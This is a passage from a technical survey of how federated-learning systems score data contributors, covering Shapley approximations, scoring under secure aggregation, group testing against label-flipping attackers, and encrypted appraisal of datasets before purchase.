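|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | Reference | 18,500 s | Not feasible | |
| Sampling, 10,000 orders | Not reported | | Reference | 19,200 s |
| Hierarchical method | 0.985 | 0.5 s | 0.965 | 14.2 s |
| GTG-Shapley | 0.810 | 12.4 s | 0.782 | 310.5 s |
| Cosine similarity | 0.355 | 0.55 s | Not reported | |

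The grouping matters most. The correlation on CheXpert fell to 0.15 with random groups, to 0.45 when all hospitals had the same mix of patients, which left no real groups to find, and to 0.68 under heavy clipping. The clipping result is a concern for federations that clip updates for differential privacy. Within a group, a moderate difference in alignment gives one member 148 times the reward of another at the chosen setting, so a hospital's payment could depend heavily on a setting that the server picks.

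### Cosine similarity

A much cheaper score compares each update $g_i$ with the average update $\bar g$. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

$$\cos(g_i,\bar g)=\frac{g_i\cdot\bar g}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert\bar g\rVert}$$

The server needs one such calculation per contributor and no test set. *Cost-TrustFL* (2025), for example, uses only the network's last layer, multiplies the cosine by the length of the update and sets negative scores to zero.

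However, agreement with the average is a poor measure of what a contributor adds, because it can reward duplicate updates more than unique ones. Suppose hospitals A and B both send the update (1, 0) and hospital C sends (0, 1). The average is (0.67, 0.33), and its cosine similarity is 0.89 with A's and B's updates and 0.45 with C's. Rewards proportional to these cosines would give A and B 40% each and C 20%. But if each direction improves the model by one point, no matter how many hospitals supply it, the Shapley value gives A and B 25% each and C 50%, because only C supplies the second direction.

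Liu and colleagues make the same objection to similarity scores in general, because a contributor who knows only part of a task gains most from others who know something different. *Rewarding the Heroes* gives the example of a hospital with rare diseases, whose updates lie far from the average. Its measurements agree with the argument. However, the paper reports the same correlation for cosine similarity (0.355) and two other identical figures on two different datasets, so one of the rows may be a copying error.

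*Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (Kuznetsov and Wang, 2026) replaces the average with a reference that the server computes by training briefly on its own validation data. The server gives a coalition a higher utility the closer its combined update comes to this reference. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, weighting contributors by the resulting scores produced the most accurate final model of the methods compared when 20% or 50% of contributors used wrong labels. But the reference depends on the quality of the validation data, and an update that teaches the model something absent from those data looks like an error.

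### How the aggregation rule changes the scores

Scores also depend on how the server combines the updates. The standard rule is a weighted average, but the server can instead take the median, carry over momentum from earlier rounds, or use Krum, which discards updates far from the others. In *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, Geimer, Fiz and State (2024) compared eight rules in more than 20,000 training runs with three or five contributors. In some federations of three, switching rules moved one contributor's share by up to half of the total reward. Differences between the weighted average and other rules reached 30% of the total. Contributors who know this have a reason to argue for the rule that favours them.

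*FEDRANDOM* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) proposes averaging out the disagreement. In each round, the server picks one of five rules at random. It repeats the whole training 30 times and averages the scores. The baseline was the average over eight fixed rules, each used for one run. Across 324 scenarios, FedRandom's scores varied less from run to run than the baseline's in 94% of cases and were closer to the assumed true contributions in 85%.

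The comparison's setup favours FedRandom. Its five rules were among the better performers in the 2024 study, while the eight fixed rules include Krum, which did worst. Each FedRandom run also mixes several rules, so its runs resemble one another. According to the abstract, the error fell by more than a third in half of the scenarios, but in the published averages it fell that much in only 3 of 36 combinations of settings.

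The assumed true contribution is each contributor's share of the records. That is reasonable when all the data are of similar quality, as they were here, but such a federation could pay by the record without doing 30 training runs. A federation most needs a score when quality differs, and the tests don't show whether resampling helps in that case.

### Where the test set comes from

All these methods except cosine similarity need data to measure improvement. Kuznetsov and Wang call a server-side validation set standard practice. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 digits and 800 photographs in one experiment, and *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (2025) assumes a small set that never leaves the server. But according to *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2023), the server has no test data in most cases. It must then test the model on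 contributors' machines, and picking those contributors at random can bias the result.

Contributors can generate the records for a synthetic test set themselves, and the server can pool them, as *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) mentions. Each contributor then supplies part of the test set used to score it.

The make-up of the test set determines whose data count as valuable. Let $p_g$ be the fraction of test patients who belong to group $g$. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies in the groups, weighted by these fractions. Because the Shapley value is linear, a contributor's score is the same weighted average of its scores $\phi_i^{(g)}$ on the separate groups:

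$$\phi_i=\sum_g p_g\,\phi_i^{(g)}$$

A hospital's score depends on the mix of patients in the test set. Suppose hospital C earns 40 points on patients with a rare disease and none on anyone else, while hospital A earns none on the rare disease and 5 points on everyone else. If 2% of the test patients have the disease, A scores 4.9 and C scores 0.8. If 20% have it, A scores 4 and C scores 8, even though neither hospital's data have changed. No single percentage is correct, because a model for general practitioners and a model for a specialist clinic will be used on different patients. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) lists the need to agree on a test set and the computation required as the two main limitations of Shapley scoring.

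Noise in the test records can also change the scores. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to the test records, as an owner might to protect patients, and left the training data unchanged. The training records' scores shrank towards zero, and fewer were positive. The experiment was not federated, and its classifier labels each case like its nearest neighbours in the training data, so even slight noise could change which training records were credited. The proposed correction rescales the scores to match those from the clean test set, so it requires access to that set.

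In *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, Naggita and LaChance (2025) found similar instability across nine tabular datasets and six scoring methods. Routine preprocessing could change the scores drastically, and the methods sometimes undervalued data from underrepresented groups.

*Data-Free Evaluation of User Contributions in Federated Learning* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) scores contributors without a test set, so nobody has to agree on the right mix of patients for one. It adapts peer prediction, a family of methods that score each participant by comparing its reports with those of others. But a hospital whose patients are unlike everyone else's may again score badly, because few other participants' reports match its own.

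## Scoring contributors when only the sum of updates is visible

The scores described so far need every contributor's separate update. Under secure aggregation, the server learns only the sum of the updates, so in each round it can test only the model it sent out and the model that all the updates produce together.

A contributor can test two more models because it knows its own update. Let $M_0$ be the model at the start of the round and $U_i$ be contributor $i$'s part of the combined update. The round then ends with $M = M_0 + \sum_i U_i$.

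| Coalition | Model | Who can build it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $M_0$ | Everyone |
| $i$ alone | $M_0 + U_i$ | Only $i$ |
| Everyone but $i$ | $M - U_i$ | Only $i$ |
| Everyone | $M$ | Everyone |

If all $N$ contributors test their models and pool the results, they cover $2N+2$ of the $2^N$ coalitions. For three hospitals, that is all eight, so honest reports would give the exact Shapley value. Four contributors cover 10 of 16 coalitions, and nine cover only 20 of 512. In a federation of four, nobody can build the model for A and B together, because neither knows the other's update. Federations of four or more therefore cannot calculate the Shapley value this way and would have to run the calculation under encryption.

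Leave-one-out scoring is still possible because it needs only $M$ and $M - U_i$. But only contributor $i$ can compute $M - U_i$, so the server has to send out the test set and trust each contributor to report its own score.

### Fair-Private and Everybody-Else

Leave-one-out uses two of the four models. Pejó and colleagues proposed in *ERCIM News* that contributors use all four, and Jaramillo Velez and colleagues developed the idea into a score called Fair-Private:

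$$\alpha(i) = \tfrac12\bigl[v(M) - v(M-U_i)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(M_0+U_i) - v(M_0)\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{FP}(i) = \frac{\alpha(i)}{\sum_j \alpha(j)}\, v(M)$$

The first bracket is the leave-one-out score and the second is what $i$ achieves alone. The fraction scales the results so that they add up to the total gain.

The score resembles the Shapley value because both are averages over coalition sizes. Hospital A adds 6 points alone, 4.5 on average when it joins one other hospital, and 2 when it joins both. The Shapley value averages all three numbers to get 4.17. Fair-Private leaves out the middle one, so $\alpha$ is 4 for A, 4 for B and 3.5 for C. Scaling these up so that they sum to 12 instead of 11.5 gives 4.17, 4.17 and 3.65, against Shapley values of 4.17, 4.17 and 3.67. The two scores should match less closely as federations grow, since with nine contributors Fair-Private uses only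 two of the nine coalition sizes.

Fair-Private satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null-player rule. Its scaling breaks linearity, which Jaramillo Velez and colleagues accept because a federation usually has a fixed budget to divide. It still relies on self-reporting. If A raises its reported $\alpha$ from 4 to 8, its score rises from 4.17 to 6.19.

Their second score, Everybody-Else, asks each contributor about the others instead of itself. Contributor $j$ reports

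$$R_j = \bigl[v(M) - v(M_0+U_j)\bigr] + \bigl[v(M-U_j) - v(M_0)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is what the others add to $j$'s model and the second is what they achieve without $j$. After some constants cancel, the score is

$$\mathrm{EE}(i) = \frac{\sum_{j\neq i} R_j}{(N-1)\sum_j R_j}\, v(M)$$

Hospital A reports (12 - 6) + 10 = 16, B also reports 16, and C reports (12 - 3) + 8 = 17. A's score uses the reports from B and C because A is the only hospital that appears in both. B's report covers A and C, while C's covers A and B. These two reports sum to 33 out of 49, which gives A a score of 4.04. B also scores 4.04, and C scores 3.92.

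Everybody-Else satisfies efficiency and symmetry but not the null-player rule. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues give an example in which A adds nothing, B adds 1 point, C adds 2, and the gains are additive. A scores 0.75 because B can report only on A and C as a pair, and the formula credits both for C's contribution. B scores 1 and C scores 1.25, although C contributed twice as much as B.

This flattening gets worse in larger federations. If gains simply add up and contributor $i$ truly adds $\phi_i$, the formula reduces to

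$$\mathrm{EE}(i) = \frac{(N-2)\,v(M) + \phi_i}{(N-1)^2}$$

If one of nine contributors supplies the entire gain, it gets 12.5% of the total score and each of the others gets 10.9%, compared with 11.1% each under an equal split. The order of the scores is still informative, but a federation that paid in proportion to them would pay everyone nearly the same.

### Lying about the others

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues assume honest training and no collusion. They call Everybody-Else resistant to manipulation because the sum used to score a contributor excludes that contributor's own report, but they acknowledge that a contributor can lower the others' scores by understating what the others add. In their brain-scan experiment with six contributors, a single contributor's report accounted for 13% to 31% of the evidence behind another's score.

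But the scores always add up to $v(M)$, so a contributor that lowers everyone else's score raises its own. It can do this by changing its report, which affects its own score through the total in the denominator. If hospital A reports 8 instead of 16, its score rises from 4.04 to 4.83, while B's falls to 3.66 and C's to 3.51. The suggested remedies are to screen the reports for anomalies or to replace the sum with a median.

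Everybody-Else limits how much a contributor can gain by lying. If the server rejects negative reports, a contributor can get at most $v(M)/(N-1)$, which is 12.5% of the total in a federation of nine. Under Fair-Private, a large enough lie can capture almost the entire total. The cap has the same cause as the flattening of scores. Each score barely depends on any one contributor's results, so a contributor gains little by falsifying them.

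### How closely the rankings match

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues tested the scores on skin-lesion photographs (ISIC2019), tissue slides (PatchCamelyon), brain scans and CIFAR-10 photographs. They divided each dataset among nine contributors with different mixes of classes and repeated every experiment ten times. The table shows the rank correlation between each score, calculated in round 10, and a Shapley value calculated round by round from unmasked updates. The last two columns give the results with 15 contributors.

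| Data | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else | Leave-one-out | Cosine similarity | Fair-Private, 15 contributors | Leave-one-out, 15 contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Brain scans | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| PatchCamelyon | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.43 |

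Adding the second pair of models improved the ranking considerably, and the advantage over leave-one-out generally widened in the larger federation. Both new scores also correlated more strongly than leave-one-out with Shapley values from full retraining (0.83 to 0.98, compared with 0.48 to 0.75). They were less accurate early in training; in round 5, their correlations with the round-by-round Shapley value were between 0.78 and 0.88.

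The small differences between Fair-Private and Everybody-Else are no reason to prefer either one. Because $R_i$ equals $2[v(M)-\alpha(i)]$ when $v(M_0)=0$, the two formulas rank honest contributors identically as long as both denominators are positive. Rank correlations also do not reveal the flattening. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues also compared the sizes of the scores, but only after subtracting the lowest score from all the others, which removes the flattening.

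In a test closer to practical use, nine contributors had labels that ranged from fully correct to fully random. Weighting the updates by either score produced a better model than plain averaging, and one nearly as good as weighting by the round-by-round Shapley value.

All these results assume that every contributor holds the same test set, with equal numbers of each class. Agreeing on one is difficult, and a contributor could train on it. Only the assumption of honest training rules this out. An earlier version of Everybody-Else by Pejó and Jaramillo Velez avoids the need for a shared test set by letting each contributor test the models on its own data. On one breast-cancer dataset, split three ways with different amounts of added noise, it came closer to the Shapley value than the self-reported scores did. But a hospital using this method would judge the others by how useful their contributions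 are for its own patients.

### Quality Inference

The server can also work out scores without any reports if different contributors take part in different rounds. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, studied a server that picks contributors at random, knows whom it picked, and tests the combined model after each round. It keeps a running score for each contributor using three rules, named after the film *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*:

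- The Good: if a round improves the model more than the previous round did, everyone in it gains a point.
- The Bad: if a round improves the model less than the next round does, everyone in it loses a point.
- The Ugly: if a round makes the model worse, everyone in it loses a point.

Suppose A and B take part in round 4 and accuracy rises by 1 percentage point, then B and C take part in round 5 and it rises by 2. Because round 5 brought the larger improvement, B and C each have 1 added to their scores, and A and B each have 1 subtracted, so A ends on -1, B on 0 and C on 1. The rules compare neighbouring rounds because improvements usually shrink during training, so a larger gain than in the previous round suggests better data. A single comparison could easily be luck, but luck should affect all contributors about equally over many rounds.

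Pejó, Tótth and Biczók ran 100 rounds on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with two kinds of network and federations of 5, 25 and 100 contributors. The contributors' labels ranged from all random for the worst to all correct for the best. In all 12 combinations, the scores ranked contributors better than chance, though less accurately in larger federations. Leave-one-out scores calculated from the separate updates ranked them more accurately. Free-riders, who sent empty updates, were harder to spot. When one of 25 contributors was a free-rider, its average score was no lower than the honest contributors' in one of the four settings.

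Pejó and colleagues call this leakage of quality information "a bug, rather than a feature". The simplest fix they suggest is for everyone to take part in every round. Hospital federations can usually do that, and Quality Inference then gives every hospital the same score.

Changing the groups can also expose the updates themselves. Suppose the updates of 3, 5 and -1 from the masking example stay the same for three rounds. If A and B take part in the first round, B and C in the second, and A and C in the third, the server learns the sums 8, 4 and 2 and can calculate A's update as (8 + 2 - 4)/2 = 3. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) proves that with $N$ contributors and random selection, the server can very probably isolate every update after about $N$ rounds, provided that each round includes a fixed fraction of the contributors and leaves out the rest.

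That is the worst case, because real updates change from round to round. But they change less as training nears its end, and a server could keep them similar by sending out the same model repeatedly. To prevent this leak, So and colleagues choose the groups so that the server can never isolate a sum of fewer than $T$ contributors, however many rounds it combines. If the federation does this by keeping the same $T$ contributors together in every round, the server can't tell their data apart either, so any score it calculates applies to the whole batch.

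### Testing overlapping groups

A federation can instead form groups deliberately. In *Transparent Contribution Evaluation for Secure Federated Learning on Blockchain* (Ma, Cao and Xiong, 2021), $n$ contributors divide into $m$ groups and run secure aggregation within each. A program on a blockchain calculates each group's Shapley value and splits it equally among the members, and all contributors can check the calculation. In a test with nine data owners whose data differed in quality, more groups brought the scores closer to the true Shapley values. But more groups also mean less privacy, because each update is hidden among only $n/m$ contributors. The groups change every round, so sums from different rounds can be combined to solve for individual updates, as before. With nine owners in three groups, four rounds could be enough to isolate every update if the updates stayed the same.

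*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) uses overlapping groups within a single round to find contributors who damage the model. The idea comes from medical group testing, in which a laboratory mixes several people's samples and tests the mixture. Suppose one group contains contributors 1, 2 and 4, and another contains 2, 3 and 5. If the first group's model performs badly and the second's performs well, contributors 2, 3 and 5 are probably harmless and the server suspects 1 or 4.

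In the main experiments, 15 contributors formed eight groups of four:

1. The contributors run secure aggregation separately in each group, so the server gets eight sums.
2. The server tests each group's model on 100 validation records and clusters the groups by their performance and by a summary of the model's final-layer parameters.
3. It treats the best-performing cluster as clean and all the other groups as contaminated.
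4. It calculates how likely each contributor is to be malicious given the eight results, allowing for a 5% chance that any one result is wrong.
5. It excludes the suspects and continues training with ordinary secure aggregation.

The method needs some groups with no malicious contributors, since the server would otherwise treat every contributor as suspect. Xhemrishi and colleagues chose the groups so that, with up to five malicious contributors, the chance that every group contains one is at most 20%. The testing round requires about twice the communication of an ordinary round, and they used it only once per training run.

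On CIFAR-10, five of the 15 contributors labelled horses as deer. Without a defence, the final model made this mistake on 38.4% of horses, and FedGT reduced the figure to 5.3%. But FedGT also excluded honest contributors, which lowered overall accuracy from 78.1% to 76.5%.

This side effect was larger for the skin-lesion data, which came from different imaging systems and varied more between contributors. Here the attackers labelled melanomas as harmless moles. FedGT cut the share of melanomas misread as moles from 38.7% to 17.7%, but accuracy averaged over the classes fell from 60.3% to 54.9%. A more cautious version, which first estimates the number of attackers and excludes only that many, kept accuracy at 61.4% and left 22.7% of melanomas misread. On CIFAR-10, the cautious version left 18.6% of horses misread. Either version can wrongly flag a hospital with unusual patients as an attacker,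 since both assess groups by how well their models perform on the validation records.

### Detect and Score

FedGT determines whom to exclude but does not score the rest. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejó, 2025) combines it with Quality Inference for federations in which everyone takes part in every round. The server forms FedGT's overlapping groups and applies Quality Inference's comparison rules to them, comparing each group with the others in the same round and with the groups in the rounds before and after. Eight groups allow 56 comparisons within one round, whereas Quality Inference originally had only one group per round.

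They had expected to use FedGT for detection and Quality Inference for scoring, but the comparison rules were better at both when contributors' data differed. The table shows results for 15 contributors after 20 rounds. For detection, 1 means the server found all five attackers and flagged nobody else. For ranking, the contributors had different shares of random labels, and 1 means the scores put them in exactly the right order. Cosine similarity and leave-one-out had access to the separate updates.

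| Data | Detection: combined method | Detection: FedGT over many rounds | Detection: cosine similarity | Ranking: combined method | Ranking: FedGT over many rounds | Ranking: leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar data | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, dissimilar data | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| ISIC2019 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

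On dissimilar data, the combined method beat leave-one-out even though it used only group sums. This is partly because leave-one-out tests one change to one coalition, while the group comparisons draw on many coalitions. The ranking test measures only label noise, so it doesn't show whether the method would detect a hospital whose correctly labelled data duplicate another's.

### The anonymity that groups give up

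With ordinary secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of all 15 contributors' updates. FedGT instead gives it the sums of eight groups of four. The server can add and subtract these sums, but Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues chose the groups so that every combination still mixes the updates of at least four contributors. They therefore describe the privacy as equal to that of secure aggregation with four contributors.

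So and colleagues explain why counting contributors in this way can overstate the protection. A combination such as $100x_1 + x_2$ contains two updates but nearly reveals $x_1$. Their stricter guarantee requires that the server can recover, at best, plain sums of at least $T$ updates.

Three hospitals cannot use group testing because it would reveal an individual update. If the server receives a sum of 8 for the updates from A and B and a sum of 7 for all three, it can subtract to find that C's update is -1.

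The guarantee of four also covers only one round of testing. That is enough for the original FedGT but not for the combined method, because Detect and Score uses different groups in each round. Two rounds give the server up to 16 sums for 15 unknown updates, so if the updates hardly changed between rounds, it might be able to solve for all of them. Xhemrishi and colleagues warn that privacy may deteriorate late in training for this reason, and leave the design of safer groups to future work.

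*FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) uses group sums to estimate each contributor's update, to find out who has trained a language model on documents without permission. The documents' owner has hidden a statistical watermark in them, and a model that trains on them picks up traces of it. For each contributor, the server requests several sums of random groups that include the contributor and several that do not, and subtracts the average of the second set from the average of the first. The other contributors' updates cancel out on average, and the owner checks the estimated update for the watermark.

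In tests with ten contributors fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, three of whom used watermarked documents, FedAttr identified all three and flagged no others. It increased training time by 6.3%. When the contributors' data were very dissimilar, it identified only 67% of those who had used watermarked documents.

Zhang and colleagues say that FedAttr preserves the privacy of secure aggregation, and they prove a limit on how much one estimate reveals about one update. But in the main experiment the server requests 100 sums per round, all from the same ten updates. Ten independent sums are enough to solve for ten updates, so a curious server could almost certainly recover all ten from a single round.

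## Appraising a dataset under encryption before it is sold or used

The scores described so far come from training, so a developer learns what a dataset is worth only after its owner has joined the federation. A developer deciding whether to buy needs the score earlier, when the owner will not show the records and the developer will not show the model or test set. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets them compute the score together while each sees only its own inputs and the result.

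Training a model under encryption is slow. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *SecDVA* that training a network with only two convolutional and two linear layers takes over 3.5 hours under MPC, even if everyone follows the protocol. For this reason, none of the four systems in this section trains a model under encryption.

### Arithmetic on split numbers

MPC commonly starts with additive secret sharing, which splits a number into random parts that add up to it. Suppose numbers wrap around at 100 and a hospital's record contains the value 6. The hospital draws 71 at random, keeps it, and sends the developer 35, because 71 + 35 = 106, which wraps around to 6. The developer learns nothing from the 35, since any value from 0 to 99 was equally likely to produce it. The developer splits a model weight of 4 in the same way, keeping 46 and sending the hospital 58.

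To add the two numbers, each party adds its own shares modulo 100. The hospital gets 71 + 58 = 129, which reduces to 29, and the developer gets 35 + 46 = 81. These add up to 110, which reduces to 10, the sum of 6 and 4.

Multiplication is harder because the product includes terms that mix one party's share with the other's. The usual solution is a triple made up of two random numbers, $a$ and $b$, and their product $c=ab$. Someone prepares the triple beforehand and splits each number into shares for the parties. Let the triple be 9, 5 and 45, and let $x$ be the record's value and $y$ the weight.

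1. Each party subtracts its share of $x$ from its share of $a$ and announces the result. The two results add up to $e = a - x = 3$.
2. They do the same with $y$ and $b$, which gives $f = b - y = 1$.
3. Each party computes its share of the product from the identity

$$xy = c - e\,b - f\,a + e f$$

Both parties now know $e$ and $f$, so this step only multiplies shares by known numbers. One party adds the last term.

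| Number | Hospital's share | Developer's share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record $x$ | 71 | 35 | 6 |
| Weight $y$ | 58 | 46 | 4 |
| $a$ | 20 | 89 | 9 |
| $b$ | 33 | 72 | 5 |
| $c$ | 60 | 85 | 45 |
| Product $xy$ | 44 | 80 | 24 |

Announcing $e$ and $f$ reveals nothing as long as neither party knows $a$ or $b$. The parties can prepare triples themselves with slower cryptography, or a third party, called the dealer, can supply them. The dealer never sees the record, but if it tells the developer that $a$ was 9, the developer can subtract 3 to get the 6.

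So far both parties have followed the protocol. If the hospital added 10 to its last share, the product would come out as 34 and the developer would not notice. Protocols that resist malicious parties attach a tag to every shared number. The tag is the number multiplied by a secret key that neither party knows in full. If the key were 17, a hospital that added 10 to a number would also have to add 170 to its tag, and without the key it could only guess that amount. If a tag doesn't match its number, the honest party stops before anyone learns the result.

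Comparisons, divisions and exponentials take many such steps, and neural networks use them throughout. Much of the engineering in these systems goes into replacing or speeding up those functions.

### Homomorphic encryption and trusted hardware

Homomorphic encryption lets one party do the arithmetic alone. The hospital encrypts its 6, the developer multiplies the ciphertext by 4 without decrypting it, and the hospital decrypts the answer, 24. Multiplying a ciphertext by an ordinary number takes much less computation than multiplying two ciphertexts. Modern schemes also pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and process them all at once, with a slight error in the results. Anyone with the decryption key can read everything encrypted under it, so whoever stores the ciphertexts must not have the key.

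Trusted hardware avoids encrypted arithmetic. A processor with a trusted execution environment, such as Intel's SGX, sets aside an area of memory, called an enclave, that is meant to be unreadable even to the machine's operator. Both parties send encrypted inputs to the enclave, which decrypts them, runs ordinary code and returns the score. This is far faster than MPC, so an enclave could simply train the model with and without the new data.

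The parties must then trust the chip's maker and the isolation of the enclave. Side-channel attacks get around the isolation by observing side effects of the computation, such as its timing or patterns of memory access. Wang and colleagues cite CipherSteal, a 2025 attack that steals a neural network's inputs by exploiting patterns in the encrypted memory. They also object to the price of the hardware and point to a growing number of physical attacks. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets*, reject enclaves because they require extra trust and have side channels. Physical attacks matter most when the developer hosts the machine, because the hospital then relies on hardware held by the party it wants to keep out.

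### Four systems and whom they trust

MPC and homomorphic encryption need no trusted chip, but they rely on assumptions about how the parties behave. Xu and colleagues designed their appraisal for one developer and one data owner. *Private Data Valuation and Fair Payment in Data Marketplaces* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lets a developer compare several owners and pay them. *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2023) uses a system called SecSV to score the members of a federation. SecDVA is also for one developer and one owner, but it accounts for the possibility that either may cheat.

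| System | Inputs | Output | Whom the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Developer: model, training data, test set. Owner: dataset | One score, or one bit, for both | Each other, to follow the protocol |
| Tian and colleagues | Each owner: dataset and encryption key. Developer: a program that predicts accuracy | For the developer: Shapley values, encrypted datasets, hashes of the keys | Either the developer or all the owners must be honest |
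| SecSV | Each contributor: encrypted models and split test records | Shapley values, for the server | Two servers and all contributors, to follow the protocol and not collude |
| SecDVA | Owner: dataset. Developer: model and test set | One score for both | A dealer, to follow the protocol and not collude |

### A score from a single step of training

Xu and colleagues avoid training by estimating how far the test error would fall if the model took one step towards fitting the new data. Let $g_{\text{test}}$ be the gradient of the error on the developer's test set, $g_{\text{new}}$ the gradient on the owner's records, and $H$ the curvature of the error on the developer's training data. Apart from a scale factor, the estimated fall is

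$$g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose a model has one parameter, with $g_{\text{test}} = -2$, $H = 4$ and $g_{\text{new}} = -0.5$. The new data would raise the parameter by 0.5/4 = 0.125. The test error falls by 2 for each unit increase in the parameter, so it would fall by 2 × 0.125 = 0.25.

The first two terms involve only the developer's own data, so the developer multiplies them without encryption and can reuse the result for every dataset on offer. Only the gradient on the owner's records and one final multiplication need MPC, which together take about as much encrypted work as one pass of training.

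One test used ten datasets of handwritten digits with increasing numbers of mislabelled 1s and 7s. The one-step estimate's scores had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the true fall in test error. A short training run under MPC took 16 times as long and reached 1.0 with the right step size, but only 0.72 with a bad one. The right step size is difficult to find because a developer can't watch the error during encrypted training. The length of $g_{\text{new}}$ alone, which took the least computation of the scores tested, ranked the ten datasets in exactly the wrong order, because the model's predictions are furthest from the given labels on mislabelled records.

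On breast-cancer records, the correlation was 0.88 with clean data and 0.81 when 10 of the 30 columns were missing. The experiments used only logistic regression, a simple model for which the theory behind the estimate holds, but the score could still fail. When one developer started with ten times as many photographs of planes as of cars, the correlation was 0.91 among datasets with at most 45% cars but 0.25 among those with at least 55% cars, so the score could hardly rank the datasets that had the most of what the developer lacked.

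### Paying for exactly the data that were appraised

An owner could have a good dataset appraised and then deliver a worse one. The order of exchange is also a problem, because a developer who pays first may receive nothing and an owner who delivers first may not be paid. Tian and colleagues deal with both problems in the same encrypted computation.

1. Each owner gives the developer a small sample. The developer trains many models on different subsets of the samples and records their accuracy. From these results it trains a predictor, which takes a set of records and estimates how accurate a model trained on them would be.
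2. Under MPC, the predictor estimates the accuracy for different coalitions of owners, which gives their Shapley values. The same computation encrypts each dataset with a key that its owner supplies and computes a hash of the key. The hash is a short fingerprint that lets anyone recognise the key later but doesn't reveal it.
3. The developer receives the Shapley values, the encrypted datasets and the hashes. To buy a dataset, it locks a payment on a blockchain that only a key matching the hash can release.
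4. The owner posts the key and collects the money, and the developer uses the key to decrypt the data. If the owner doesn't post the key by a deadline, the money goes back to the developer.

The owner cannot swap in a different dataset because the computation encrypts the same records that it scores. Posting the key makes it public, but only the developer has the ciphertext, so no one else can decrypt the records. An owner who finds the offer too low can withhold the key.

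For 2,000 handwritten digits, the encrypted part took up to 4 hours with both parties in the same country and up to 10 hours across borders. For 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, it took up to 5 hours in the same country and up to 16 across borders. These times exclude preparing the triples. Most of the work runs between the developer and one owner at a time, so extra owners add little time at first. With 100 records per owner, the steps that involve everybody took longer than the rest only when there were 13 or more participants.

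Tian and colleagues measured accuracy on an unencrypted version. They added more noise to some owners' data than to others', and the ranking by noise and the ranking by Shapley value had a correlation above 0.5 in every setting. This correlation is modest, but removing datasets in order of their scores changed the model's accuracy about as much as removing them in order of Shapley values from real training.

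The sample is the weak point, because it discloses real records before any payment. About 5% of each dataset was enough to train a useful predictor, but a developer who trained its actual model on the same 5% reached only about 60% accuracy. An owner might also choose its best records as the sample. In a test with eight owners, those who held noisy data but shared clean samples still received negative Shapley values. The system is mainly meant for unlabelled data, so it would not catch an owner whose labels are wrong.

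### Shapley values from encrypted models

SecSV is for federations whose contributors encrypt their models before sending them to the server. The server can combine the encrypted models of any coalition, but to score the coalition it has to test the combined model on records that are also private. Zheng and colleagues first built a baseline, HESV, that encrypts both the models and the test records, so every layer of the network requires multiplying ciphertexts by ciphertexts.

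SecSV encrypts only the models and uses secret sharing to split each test record into two shares, one for each of two servers. Each server multiplies the encrypted layer by its own unencrypted share, and the two results add up to the layer's encrypted output. A contributor decrypts this output, applies the non-linear function, splits the result again and returns the shares for the next layer. The outputs of successive layers go to different contributors, because anyone who saw both the input and the output of a layer could solve for its weights.

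SecSV also skips test records that the models of two coalitions both classify correctly, on the assumption that their combined model will too. Zheng and colleagues prove that this assumption holds for linear classifiers, and it rarely failed in their tests on neural networks.

The table shows results for five contributors over ten rounds, which requires testing 310 combined models. The error is the distance between the estimated and exact lists of scores, in percentage points of accuracy. The SecSV times are calculated from the reported speedups.

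| Task | Model | HESV | SecSV | Speedup | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News classification | Logistic | 73 minutes | 10 minutes | 7.2 times | 0.10 |
| Bank marketing | Logistic | 49 minutes | 80 seconds | 36.6 times | 0.09 |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional network | 76 hours | 3 hours | 25.8 times | 0.64 |
| Matching microRNA to its targets | Recurrent network | 114 hours | 10 hours | 11.8 times | 1.82 |

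The scores are close to exact, but ten contributors would need 10,230 tests instead of 310.

The speedup depends on a second server that must not collude with the first, since together they could reassemble everyone's test records. All contributors share one decryption key, so one contributor colluding with either server could expose everyone's models. Zheng and colleagues consider this unlikely among organisations that obey the law and have reputations to protect. Their security argument requires at least four contributors, which excludes the federation of three hospitals.

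### Estimating the result of training without training

SecDVA defines the value of a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ as the gain in utility, on the developer's test set $\mathcal{T}$, that training on it would bring. To avoid the training, Wang and colleagues treat the network's outputs $f$ as if they changed in proportion to its parameters $\theta$:

$$f(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx f(\theta) + J\,\Delta\theta$$

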